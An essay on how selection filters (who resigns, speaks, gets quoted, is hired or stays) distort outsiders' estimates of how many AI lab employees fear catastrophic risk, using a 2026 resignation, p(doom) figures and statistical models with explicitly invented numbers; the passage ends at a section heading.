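# What leaks and departures from AI labs show about insiders' beliefs on catastrophic risk

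## Insider testimony and the people it is taken to represent

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, were racing towards AI systems that improve themselves, and that neither company was acting responsibly. His most widely shared sentence was "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and he put the date at the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

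Researchers had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings for several years. Outsiders learn what insiders think mostly when someone resigns, leaks a document, signs a letter or agrees to an interview. An insider is any current or former employee or executive of a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Coxon's sentence is about thousands of such people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that month and OpenAI about 4,500, and Coxon had not polled them.

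What share of a lab's staff, and what share of its executives, hold the belief he ascribed to them, and how strongly do they hold it? Answering this would not show whether they are right, since people at a lab could greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### One researcher's view of two companies

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried commodity trading and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research, according to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before anyone tunes its behaviour. This background is unusual among people who leave with public warnings, many of whom worked on safety. TechSpot dates his move to Anthropic to July 2026, but he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had been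 there four months, which would put the move around May. Either way, he worked at OpenAI for about three years and at Anthropic for a few months.

He described the two companies differently. In the resignation thread, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, he wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well and race anyway. By his own account, the famous sentence does not fit a good part of OpenAI's staff. In a TIME profile, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said OpenAI has many more people who came only for the money or have not thought about the stakes. He added that OpenAI's guarded culture made it hard to tell what its executives really thought. People talked openly at Anthropic, but he had only just joined it.

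Before leaving, Coxon discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's path carried significant risks. Such conversations can show that a view exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, since people choose whom they confide in. "Significant risks" is also a much milder claim than that everyone will die by 2030. Coxon's account is a colleague report, an insider's statement about what other people at the lab believe, and its value depends on how many colleagues he heard from and how he came to hear from them.

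Forlini complained that he produced no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and the journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom she quotes, said that Coxon revealed no non-public information. As a criticism of his charge that the companies act irresponsibly, this seems fair. It has less force against his claim about beliefs, where a few screenshots would show only that a few people are afraid. A count would settle that claim, and he had none to give. (He rejects the label "whistleblower" himself, on the ground that he was only saying in public what AI researchers say to each other in private.)

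News reports then changed the size of the group. In the Associated Press story *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Coxon warns only that "some" people in AI development think the technology might endanger human life before the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) made the group larger by dropping his "many" and reporting that staff at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. Nobody seriously doubts that some people building AI think it might endanger human life, but how widely they share that view is disputed.

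### Whose belief

"The people building AI" could mean everyone who works at the company, including recruiters, lawyers and the sales team. It could also mean the few dozen people who decide what the company does, or the research and engineering staff who make the models. Coxon probably meant the last of these.

The share of insiders who are worried depends on which insiders are counted. Suppose a lab employs 50 leaders, 1,450 researchers and 3,500 others, and that 80% of the leaders, half of the researchers and 15% of the others think AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. That makes 40 leaders, 725 researchers and 525 others, or about 26% of the company's 5,000 employees. Most of the leaders would be worried, even though most of the staff would not. These numbers are made up, but some testimony supports the pattern. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at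 Anthropic, wrote in reply to Coxon that the more senior employees are the more concerned ones.

The relevant population depends on the question. Predicting whether a lab will slow down requires knowing what its leaders believe. To learn how the technology looks up close, a reader needs the views of researchers, ideally those who have used the unreleased models. For a petition open to all staff, such as the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, the natural denominator is the total number of employees, though a reader may care more about which teams signed.

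Pooling the labs adds another distortion. If Coxon is right about the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic, an average over both describes neither.

### Belief, statement and action

A person's belief is the probability of a catastrophe they would give in private if the answer had no consequences for them. A statement is what they tell a reporter, a colleague or a court. An action is something they do, such as resigning, signing an open letter or staying in the job. Outsiders see only the statements and actions, so they have to infer the belief and can easily get it wrong.

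Coxon, for example, would have seemed unworried to anyone judging by his conduct in 2025. Yet according to the Hindustan Times profile, he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could destroy humanity, while still at school. At OpenAI he worried about AI that would exceed human abilities, but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow its development if necessary. When a friend tried to talk him out of pretraining work because it might be dangerous for the world, he stayed. Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered him as a "normal researcher", and friends did not think him especially likely to quit over ethics.

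Staying at a lab is weak evidence that an employee is unworried about catastrophic risk. Coxon told TIME that colleagues who shared his fears kept working because they thought the race would go on regardless, and the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and kept his job.

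Public statements can understate or overstate how worried insiders are. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". Critics of the companies think that executives play up the danger. Both Coxon and the critics consider public statements a bad measure of what executives think.

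### What p(doom) measures

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers call a person's estimate of this chance their p(doom), where p stands for probability. The term is less exact than it sounds, because speakers differ in which outcomes they count as doom and over how many years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls it a catch-all for both malicious people using AI as a weapon and AI systems escaping control.

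One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the outcome it describes. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021 and joined its board in September 2026, put the chance of "doom" soon after the arrival of human-level AI at up to about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. These figures are consistent, since a future can go irreversibly wrong while most people survive, but a headline writer can pick either one. Figures from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have also been attached to different descriptions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave his range of 10–25% as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". A year later, his 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean the same thing.

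| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | up to about 50% | "doom" | soon after human-level AI | Fortune |
| Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, many or most humans dead | not stated | Fortune |
| Amodei, 2024 | 10–25% | AI "could destroy humanity" | not stated | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
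| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | human extinction | not stated | Axios |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | next ten years | Axios |

Coxon's sentence doesn't give a probability. "Could" is true of anything with a probability above zero. Even if "earnestly" rules out one-in-a-billion cases, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sincerely say that AI could kill us all. They would probably disagree about almost everything else, including whether to keep building it. Any claim about what "most insiders believe" therefore needs a probability threshold, since it may be true at 1% but false at 10%.

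It needs a date too. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's sentence, but his ten years run to 2036 and Coxon's decade ends around 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 points of it would fall before the end of 2030. (Hardly anyone expects an even spread. The point is only that agreeing about the next ten years leaves a lot of room to disagree about the next four.)

A stated 10% may also be less precise than it looks. Axios notes that people inside a lab can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear something like an aircraft's failure rate.

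### How outsiders learn what insiders think

Channels differ in who decides to make an insider's views public. With resignations, open letters and interviews, the insider decides. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything. His resignation was therefore also planned publicity.

Leaks and court exhibits can reveal the views of people who never chose to speak, although someone still selects which documents to release. Surveys come closest to putting the same question to everyone, but they only record the views of those who respond, and a survey of machine-learning researchers in general covers a different group from lab staff.

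Executives' speeches and company documents pass through people whose job is to protect the company. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing circulated among investors, and reporters saw it before its official publication. The Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), counted 80 of its 261 pages on risks. The public version followed in October with 93 pages of risks out of 335, including, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, this warning is conditional on people building and running advanced systems without enough safeguards. Securities law obliges a company to list what could hurt its shareholders,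 so the passage is good evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers thought prudent to disclose, but it gives almost no indication of how many of the 5,300 employees worry about such risks.

### Three readings of the warnings

Coxon believes the warnings reveal what most insiders think. In support of this, he came from the mainstream of the research staff, and senior colleagues backed him within a day. Axios also reports that its journalists talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked". But those dozens are a small, self-selected group among nearly ten thousand insiders, and Axios concedes in the same article that nobody can validate the warnings.

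Others hold that the warnings, even if sincere, come from an unrepresentative minority. Coxon spent his early twenties among London's "rationalists", an intellectual community in which AI catastrophe is a familiar topic. After deciding to leave, he took advice from AI safety advocates, and nonprofits with a long record of such warnings spread his message. The two colleagues who endorsed him both lead safety research. The witnesses also know each other. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August and then warned publicly that "we may not survive this", had been on the same six-person British mathematics olympiad team as Coxon. Because they move in the same circle, their resignations are weaker evidence of wider concern among insiders than two resignations by strangers would be.

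Some people suspect the warnings are marketing. Fear makes the product look powerful, they argue, which raises the company's valuation and invites regulation that only the largest firms can afford, and Anthropic was weeks away from a listing that might value it at $2 trillion. This argument looks weak for Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns OpenAI equity. It is more plausible for the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger granted in testimony to Canadian members of parliament (recorded on openparliament.ca) that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he called the idea of a "corporate PR stunt" demonstrably false, because the worry is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus does not fit the marketing argument very well either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its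 S-1*, read it as playing down the danger, even though investors are the people hype should be aimed at. This is only modest evidence, since prospectuses are cautious by nature.

The readings predict different results for a hypothetical secret ballot in which every employee writes down a probability of extinction by 2036. If Coxon is right, most of the research staff would write something well above 1%. On the minority view, a small group would write high numbers and the rest would write very low ones or leave the ballot blank. On the marketing view, the people now giving warnings would write lower numbers than they give in public. Coxon, by contrast, predicts that executives' ballots would show more fear than their interviews do.

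## How a filter changes the share of worried voices

Nobody has held such a ballot, so outsiders have to work backwards from the insiders they hear to the ones they don't. The arithmetic is short. Call an employee worried if their p(doom) is at or above some threshold, for instance 10% by 2036, and unworried if it is below. Let w be the worried share of a lab's staff. In a given year, outsiders hear from a fraction a of the worried staff and a fraction b of the unworried. If the lab has N employees, that makes Nwa worried voices and N(1 − w)b unworried ones. N cancels out of the proportion, so the worried share of the voices is

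wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

The effect of the filter is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of worried people for each unworried one. Among staff the odds are w / (1 − w), and among the voices they are wa / ((1 − w)b). Therefore

observed odds = true odds × a/b

The selection ratio, a/b, is how many times more likely outsiders are to hear from a worried insider than from an unworried one. If it equals 1, the voices outsiders hear are a fair sample of insiders.

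### An illustrative lab

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees and 20% of them are worried. Outsiders hear from 2% of the worried staff and 0.1% of the unworried. That gives an average of 4 worried voices and 0.8 unworried ones, so 83% of the voices are worried. In odds, worried staff are outnumbered 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the selection ratio of 20 (2% divided by 0.1%) gives 5 to 1 among the voices. This happens even if everyone who speaks is honest, and even though 98% of the worried staff stay quiet.

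A reader has to run this backwards, dividing the observed odds by a selection ratio that nobody has measured.

| Selection ratio | True share if 50% of voices are worried | True share if 83% are | True share if 95% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 16% |

The same 83% share of worried voices could come from a lab where half the staff are worried or from one where about 5% are. Most disagreements about what the warnings reveal are in effect about which row of this table to use.

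Medical researchers can sometimes measure the ratio. UK Biobank, a large health study, invited about 9 million people and recruited about 500,000. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of the participants smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. Dividing the population's odds of smoking by the participants' odds gives 1.90, so non-smokers were nearly twice as likely to take part as smokers, assuming that the people invited smoked at the national rate. This calculation was possible because the national smoking rate was already known. The ratio was sizeable even though joining a health study has little to do with smoking. Resigning with a public warning depends heavily on being worried, so a ratio far above 2 would not be surprising.

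Modest ratios can also combine into a large one, because the filters act one after another and their ratios multiply. If worried staff are twice as likely to leave, worried leavers are five times as likely to explain themselves in public, and editors are twice as likely to print what they say, the overall ratio is 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. Hiring, by contrast, changes w itself, because it determines who is on the staff.

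Staff also differ in how worried they are, and outsiders are probably most likely to hear from the most worried. Suppose 80% of staff put the risk at 1%, another 15% put it at 10%, and the last 5% put it at 50%. If outsiders hear from 0.1%, 1% and 4% of these groups respectively, the average estimate is 4.8% among all staff but about 27% among those heard. Even if everyone reports their belief honestly, the average outsiders hear is more than five times the staff average.

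### What the number of voices adds

How readily people speak overall affects the number of voices but not the share that are worried, which depends on the ratio a/b. If both groups in the illustrative lab became ten times as likely to speak, outsiders would hear 40 worried voices and 8 unworried ones, and the worried share would still be 83%.

Hearing more voices reduces the role of luck. Suppose six insiders speak, five of them worried, and a reader knows that the selection ratio is exactly 20. A standard 95% confidence interval for the worried share of voices runs from 36% to nearly 100%, which corresponds to 3% to 92% of the staff being worried. With 50 worried voices out of 60, the range for the staff narrows to roughly 11–36%. But if the reader doesn't know whether the ratio is 5 or 100, hearing more voices won't help them find out, because all the voices come through the same filter.

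A count of worried voices gives only a lower bound on the share of staff who are worried. If four people in a lab of 1,000 sincerely voice worry, at least 0.4% of the staff are worried. Estimating the actual share also requires the rate a at which worried employees speak. One would expect four to speak if 200 were worried and each had a 2% chance of speaking, or if 20 were worried and each had a 20% chance.

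A worried employee's departure from a large company is weak evidence of how many others there are worried. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each worried employee has a 2% chance of going public in a given year. If 1% of the staff are worried, that is 50 people, and the chance that at least one goes public that year is about 64%. If 10% are worried, it is practically certain that at least one will. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then learned only that at least one person had gone public, should raise their probability that 10% are worried from 50% to about 61%.

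Ten such leavers in a year would all but rule out the company with 50 worried employees, which should produce about one. This assumes that the ten decided independently of one another and that the 2% is roughly right, since a small but unusually outspoken group could also produce ten.

### Evidence chosen by someone with an aim

The formula treats insiders as coming into view at fixed rates, but often somebody chooses which ones the public hears from. A campaign group looks for alarming testimony, and a company's press office prefers reassuring testimony. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) asks how to learn from a "clever arguer" who makes only true statements but chooses which truths to mention.

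Yudkowsky's simplest case is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those three flips. Three possible rules for choosing which flips to report show how widely it can vary.

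| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and report whatever they show | 89% |
| Name three heads whenever there are at least three to name | 59% |
| Name every flip that came up heads | 6% |

If the speaker chose in advance which three flips to report, each reported head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so three heads raise the odds from even to 8 to 1. A speaker who names three heads whenever there are at least three could do so 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with one that favours tails, so the announcement is only weak evidence of which coin it is. If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails.

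How much three worried employees reveal about a company depends on how they were chosen. If a reporter draws three names at random from the staff list and all three are worried, that is good evidence that worry is common there. A campaigner who wants three worried insiders from a staff of 5,000 can find them almost whatever the true share of worried staff is, so producing them is very weak evidence about that share. But if the campaigner would have presented every worried employee and produced only three, worry at the company is rare.

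So testimony in favour of a conclusion can rationally lower a listener's confidence in it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on the Gwern website, gets the same result from a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and the listener knows that someone has held some back. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky says that belief should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop when he stops, because the listener then learns that the arguer has no more. Belief should likewise drop when a campaign built on insider testimony runs out of new insiders and returns to quoting the old ones.

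Selection makes the count of worried insiders unreliable, but it doesn't weaken their arguments. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes, since a true fact is still evidence no matter who chose to mention it. Coxon's reasons for thinking AI dangerous would be just as good or bad if a stranger had written them down. Selection can also bias the count in either direction, so three calm engineers chosen by a press office are no better a sample than three frightened ones chosen by a campaign.

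Courts guard against clever arguers by hearing both sides, since each is expected to bring out what the other hides. Similarly, a lab that thought Coxon had misdescribed its staff could answer him with its own anonymous survey. If it publishes nothing, should readers conclude that the results would be embarrassing?

### Whether silence gives bad news away

Under certain conditions they should, as two economists showed in the same year. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the true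 number.

Smith illustrates this reasoning, known as unravelling, with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Observers will then expect a silent student to have a 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, and students just above that level want to reveal theirs too. This continues until observers assume that any silent student has the worst possible grade.

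Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misstate them. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he has heard. Similarly, if a reporter has room for three quotations and wants the most alarming ones available, a sensible reader will assume that everyone else interviewed said something milder than the mildest of the three.

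All this depends on the audience knowing that the silent party has something to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's prospects. In the version that Smith presents, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones, which *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* calls pooling.

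Applying Smith's equation to the grades shows how much this protects people. If half the students have no grades yet and can't prove it, everyone with grades below about 2.83 stays silent, and observers treat every silent student as a 2.83. If only a tenth have no grades, the cut-off drops to about 2.48, so even a small share of students without grades lets many others hide low ones. A downside to speaking has a similar effect. Even if every student has grades, a downside equivalent to losing 0.3 grade points keeps everyone below 2.6 silent.

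A lab deciding whether to publish a staff survey is a fairly close match for Grossman's seller, since outside auditors could check the result. But outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has run such a survey, which puts them in the position of Dye's investors. They also don't know which result the lab would regard as bad. Widespread fear might alarm investors and regulators, while widespread calm could make a safety-minded company's public statements look hollow. Its lawyers might prefer that no such document existed, whatever it said. (Even ordinary companies fit the theory imperfectly. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.)

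Hardly any of the assumptions hold for individual employees. The apple seller gets a better price by revealing a full box, but an unworried engineer gains little by announcing that she is unworried. Nobody can check her beliefs the way a buyer can count apples, and she could lose her job for speaking to the press about her employer. She may also have no estimate to disclose, like the OpenAI staff Coxon described, which would put her in much the same position as Dye's uninformed manager.

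Neither critics nor defenders of the labs can therefore claim that silent employees agree with them because anyone who disagreed would have said so. How far silence should shift an estimate of the share who are worried depends on whether worried or calm employees keep quiet more often, and by how much.

### Risk and grievance among leavers

A filter can inflate the share of worried people, and it can also create a link between two unrelated traits. Munafò and colleagues explain this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads, so the two results are related among the tosses that ring the bell. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causes "collide" in one effect and the researcher looks only at cases where the effect occurred.

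Leaving a lab can act as the bell. Suppose that 20% of the 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophic risk and 20% have a grievance, over pay or a manager, and that the two are unrelated. Either one gives a person a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and having both adds nothing. People with neither leave at a rate of 1%. (These numbers are invented as well.)

| | Staff | Expected leavers |
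|---|---|---|
| Worried, with a grievance | 40 | 4 |
| Worried, no grievance | 160 | 16 |
| Unworried, with a grievance | 160 | 16 |
| Unworried, no grievance | 640 | 6.4 |

Among the staff, a fifth of both the worried and the unworried have a grievance. Among the leavers, 20% of the worried have one, compared with 71% of the unworried, because unworried employees need some reason other than worry to leave. Someone who studied only the leavers might wrongly conclude that worried employees are unusually contented and leave purely on principle.

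When someone resigns from a lab, supporters argue that the person's fear must be real because they had no quarrel with the company and gave up a fortune. This is a sound inference about the person who left, because 71% of the leavers without a grievance in the table are worried, compared with 20% of those with one. But it has no bearing on their former colleagues, 20% of whom are worried whether or not the leaver had a grievance.

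Opponents do the reverse and look for a missed promotion. Finding one weakens the case that fear drove the person out, but in this example it only lowers the probability that the person is worried back to 20%, the same as for any employee. It gives no reason to think the leaver is less worried than the people who stayed, and if the leaver has publicly described their fears, that is further evidence that they are worried.

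Doctors encountered this problem long before anyone studied it in tech companies. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recalls a professor who found in autopsy records that arteriosclerosis and cancer tended not to occur together. Different death rates could have produced this pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living. Autopsy records include only people who have died, just as a list of leavers includes only people who have left.

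Munafò and colleagues give a more recent example from a British study of mothers and children. Among 7,046 mothers, a genetic score that predicts smoking had no detectable relation to having a degree (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no relation). The researchers also looked at a smaller group, selected because their families had given DNA samples at several points over the years. Mothers in this group were less likely to smoke and more likely to have a degree. Among the 791 with the relevant data, the odds ratio was 1.20 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.41). This result is only just distinguishable from chance, but selection would be expected to create this kind of link.

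The direction of the false link between worry and grievance depends on how the two motives combine. In the invented lab, either was enough to make someone leave, so they looked like alternatives. If each motive instead multiplied the chance of leaving by a fixed factor, no link would appear. It may take both fear of the technology and anger at the employer to make someone go public despite the consequences. Most public leavers would then be frightened and angry, and outsiders could easily mistake fear of AI for a form of resentment, even if the two were unrelated among the staff.

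## Who joins an AI lab, who stays and who leaves

Some researchers apply to an AI lab, while others would never work there. The lab rejects most applicants, and some of the people it hires leave within a few years. If worry about catastrophic risk influences any of these choices, the share of worried people among the lab's employees will differ from the share among AI researchers in general, and the share among its former employees may differ from both.

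### Sorting by fit

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a general version of this process in 1987. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people seek out workplaces that suit their personality and values, employers choose applicants who resemble the existing staff, and employees who fit badly leave. Each step makes the staff more alike. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, which summarises the model, gives the example of a start-up whose risk-loving founders attract and hire engineers like themselves. Cautious recruits feel out of place and leave within a year, and five years later the company's leaders wonder why they can't find the careful people they now need.

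Tests of the model have given it moderate support. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality varied with the employer. Data from a single point in time can only show that organisations differ from one another. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that such data can't show whether each organisation grows more uniform over time. They therefore collected data in several waves, and found that selection did most to make an organisation's members alike, while attraction did most to make organisations different from each other.

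The effect of attraction can also be weak. In *Do People Make the Place?*, an early experiment, people had to choose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured.

All of these studies concern personality and motivation. Worry about AI catastrophe bears much more directly on whether to work at an AI lab than extraversion does, so sorting by worry could well be stronger, though this is a guess. However, Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, warn that an apparent effect of personality can be an effect of occupation, because different occupations attract different people. If Anthropic's staff turned out to be more worried than OpenAI's, the reason might be that more of them do safety research.

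### Evaporative cooling

Departures can change a group's average opinion even if nobody in it changes their mind. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) suggests this could explain why cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The first person to walk out is probably one of the sceptics, which leaves the remaining members more fervent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to the way physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, since each takes more than its share of the energy with it. The usual explanation for the cults' fervour is instead that members who have given away their property can't bear to admit a mistake.

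Those who remain may also become more extreme themselves, because they now hear fewer moderate arguments. The most moderate person left then stands out and may be the next to go. Yudkowsky's evidence is anecdotal, including a split among Ayn Rand's followers and a mailing list that moved to the left after most of its libertarians quit. These anecdotes make the mechanism plausible but don't measure it.

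At a lab where worry is unusual, the worried people are the ones who leave. For example, a team of ten might have p(doom) estimates of 50%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 3% and 2%, which average 14%. If the two most worried people leave, the average drops to 7.5%, and the person at 20% becomes the most pessimistic by a wide margin. If that person leaves too, the average drops to 5.7%. At a lab where most people are worried, the less worried people would leave instead, and the average would rise.

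### Three modest filters in a row

The effects of these stages multiply, like those of the filters on who gets heard. Suppose a field has two labs and 10,000 qualified researchers, 30% of them worried. At the first lab, 5% of the worried researchers apply, compared with 10% of the unworried. The lab hires 20% of its worried applicants and 25% of the others. Within two years, 40% of the worried recruits leave, compared with 20% of the unworried. At the second lab, the rates for worried and unworried researchers are swapped at every stage.

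| | First lab: worried / unworried | Worried share | Second lab: worried / unworried | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 3,000 / 7,000 | 30% | 3,000 / 7,000 | 30% |
| Applicants | 150 / 700 | 18% | 300 / 350 | 46% |
| Recruits | 30 / 175 | 15% | 75 / 70 | 52% |
| Still there after two years | 18 / 140 | 11% | 60 / 42 | 59% |
| Left within two years | 12 / 35 | 26% | 15 / 28 | 35% |

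None of the rates differs by more than a factor of two, yet one lab ends up with 11% of its staff worried and the other with 59%. The views of the field as a whole are therefore a poor guide to what the staff of either lab think.

The last two rows matter most for anyone who listens to former employees. At the first lab, leavers are more than twice as likely to be worried as the people still there, so judging the current staff by them would overstate the staff's worry. At the second lab, it would understate it. Both errors would occur even if every leaver spoke in public.

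### OpenAI from the inside

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, has described these filters at his own company. He did so in comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI catastrophe is a regular topic. (A later reply in the thread credits the comments to "leogao". Posting elsewhere under that name, leogao writes as a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally.)

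The essay describes a hypothetical company that hires only people who think the risk of extinction is low enough to accept. Estimates vary, so such people exist even if the true risk is high. Every employee would sincerely believe the company was acting well, and nobody would have had to bribe or silence them.

Gao thinks that selective hiring is "very real". He writes that many people who take the risk of extinction seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often leave, in large part because they become very stressed. Most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. He knows of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on concerns about extinction, and he calls the circumstances complicated.

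Employees can feel sidelined even if nobody is hostile to them. According to Gao, promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company. Alignment research gets much more support if it also improves a model's capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already on sale. Someone who wants to study the dangers of much more powerful future systems will find support harder to get.

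Another commenter objected that if worried people stay away, and those already inside feel sidelined, then OpenAI has actively filtered against them. Gao considers much of this normal for a large company. He says that maintaining a shared culture takes constant effort once a company has more than ten people, and that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year he has been there. Newcomers from Google and Amazon bring their old employers' habits and cluster together. The two disagree mainly about how far OpenAI is to blame, which doesn't affect how many worried people work there.

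Gao calls his account a guess, and he can't know most people's reasons for turning down a job or not applying. He is also sceptical of anecdotes in general. After surveying people about whether they knew what AGI (artificial general intelligence) was, he wrote that reliably detecting a ten-point change from one year to the next takes about 400 people in each year. Still, he is well placed to notice worried colleagues leaving, even if he can't say how many potential colleagues stayed away.

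### The 2024 safety departures

For *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, meaning techniques to keep future, much more capable systems from causing a catastrophe. By August 2024, about 14 of them (47%) had left, leaving about 16.

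The departures included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo compiled both approximate figures himself after leaving. A different definition of AGI safety work would change the figure of 30, and the count leaves out anyone who joined during the year. In the statement Goldman quotes, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no count of its own.

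Whether 47% is unusual depends on ordinary turnover, which we can roughly estimate from Briefly's *Reflections on OpenAI*, a summary of a former employee's account. The company had a little over 1,000 people when this employee arrived and over 3,000 a year later, when the employee was in the top 30% by length of service. Since 30% of 3,000 is 900, about 900 of the original 1,000 or so were apparently still there, and around a tenth had left. This estimate isn't very reliable because the figures are so round. If the employee was really in the top 25%, about a quarter had left, and if it was the top 33%, hardly anyone had.

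The safety staff left faster than any of these rates would predict. Even if a quarter of OpenAI's staff normally left over such a period, a group of 30 would lose 14 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes each person decided independently. Kokotajlo said nobody coordinated the departures and described people "individually giving up", but some causes were shared. For example, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, and dissolving any team would probably lead to extra resignations.

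What the people who left believed is less certain. Kokotajlo could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on AGI safety. However, he had friends who were still working on AGI safety there, and some staff had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. The count can't show whether the 14 who left were more worried than the 16 who stayed.

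He also described something close to Yudkowsky's second effect. He said that the majority at a company and the incentives of its staff both influence what staff consider a reasonable view, so he wasn't surprised that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

### Why growth matters more than departures

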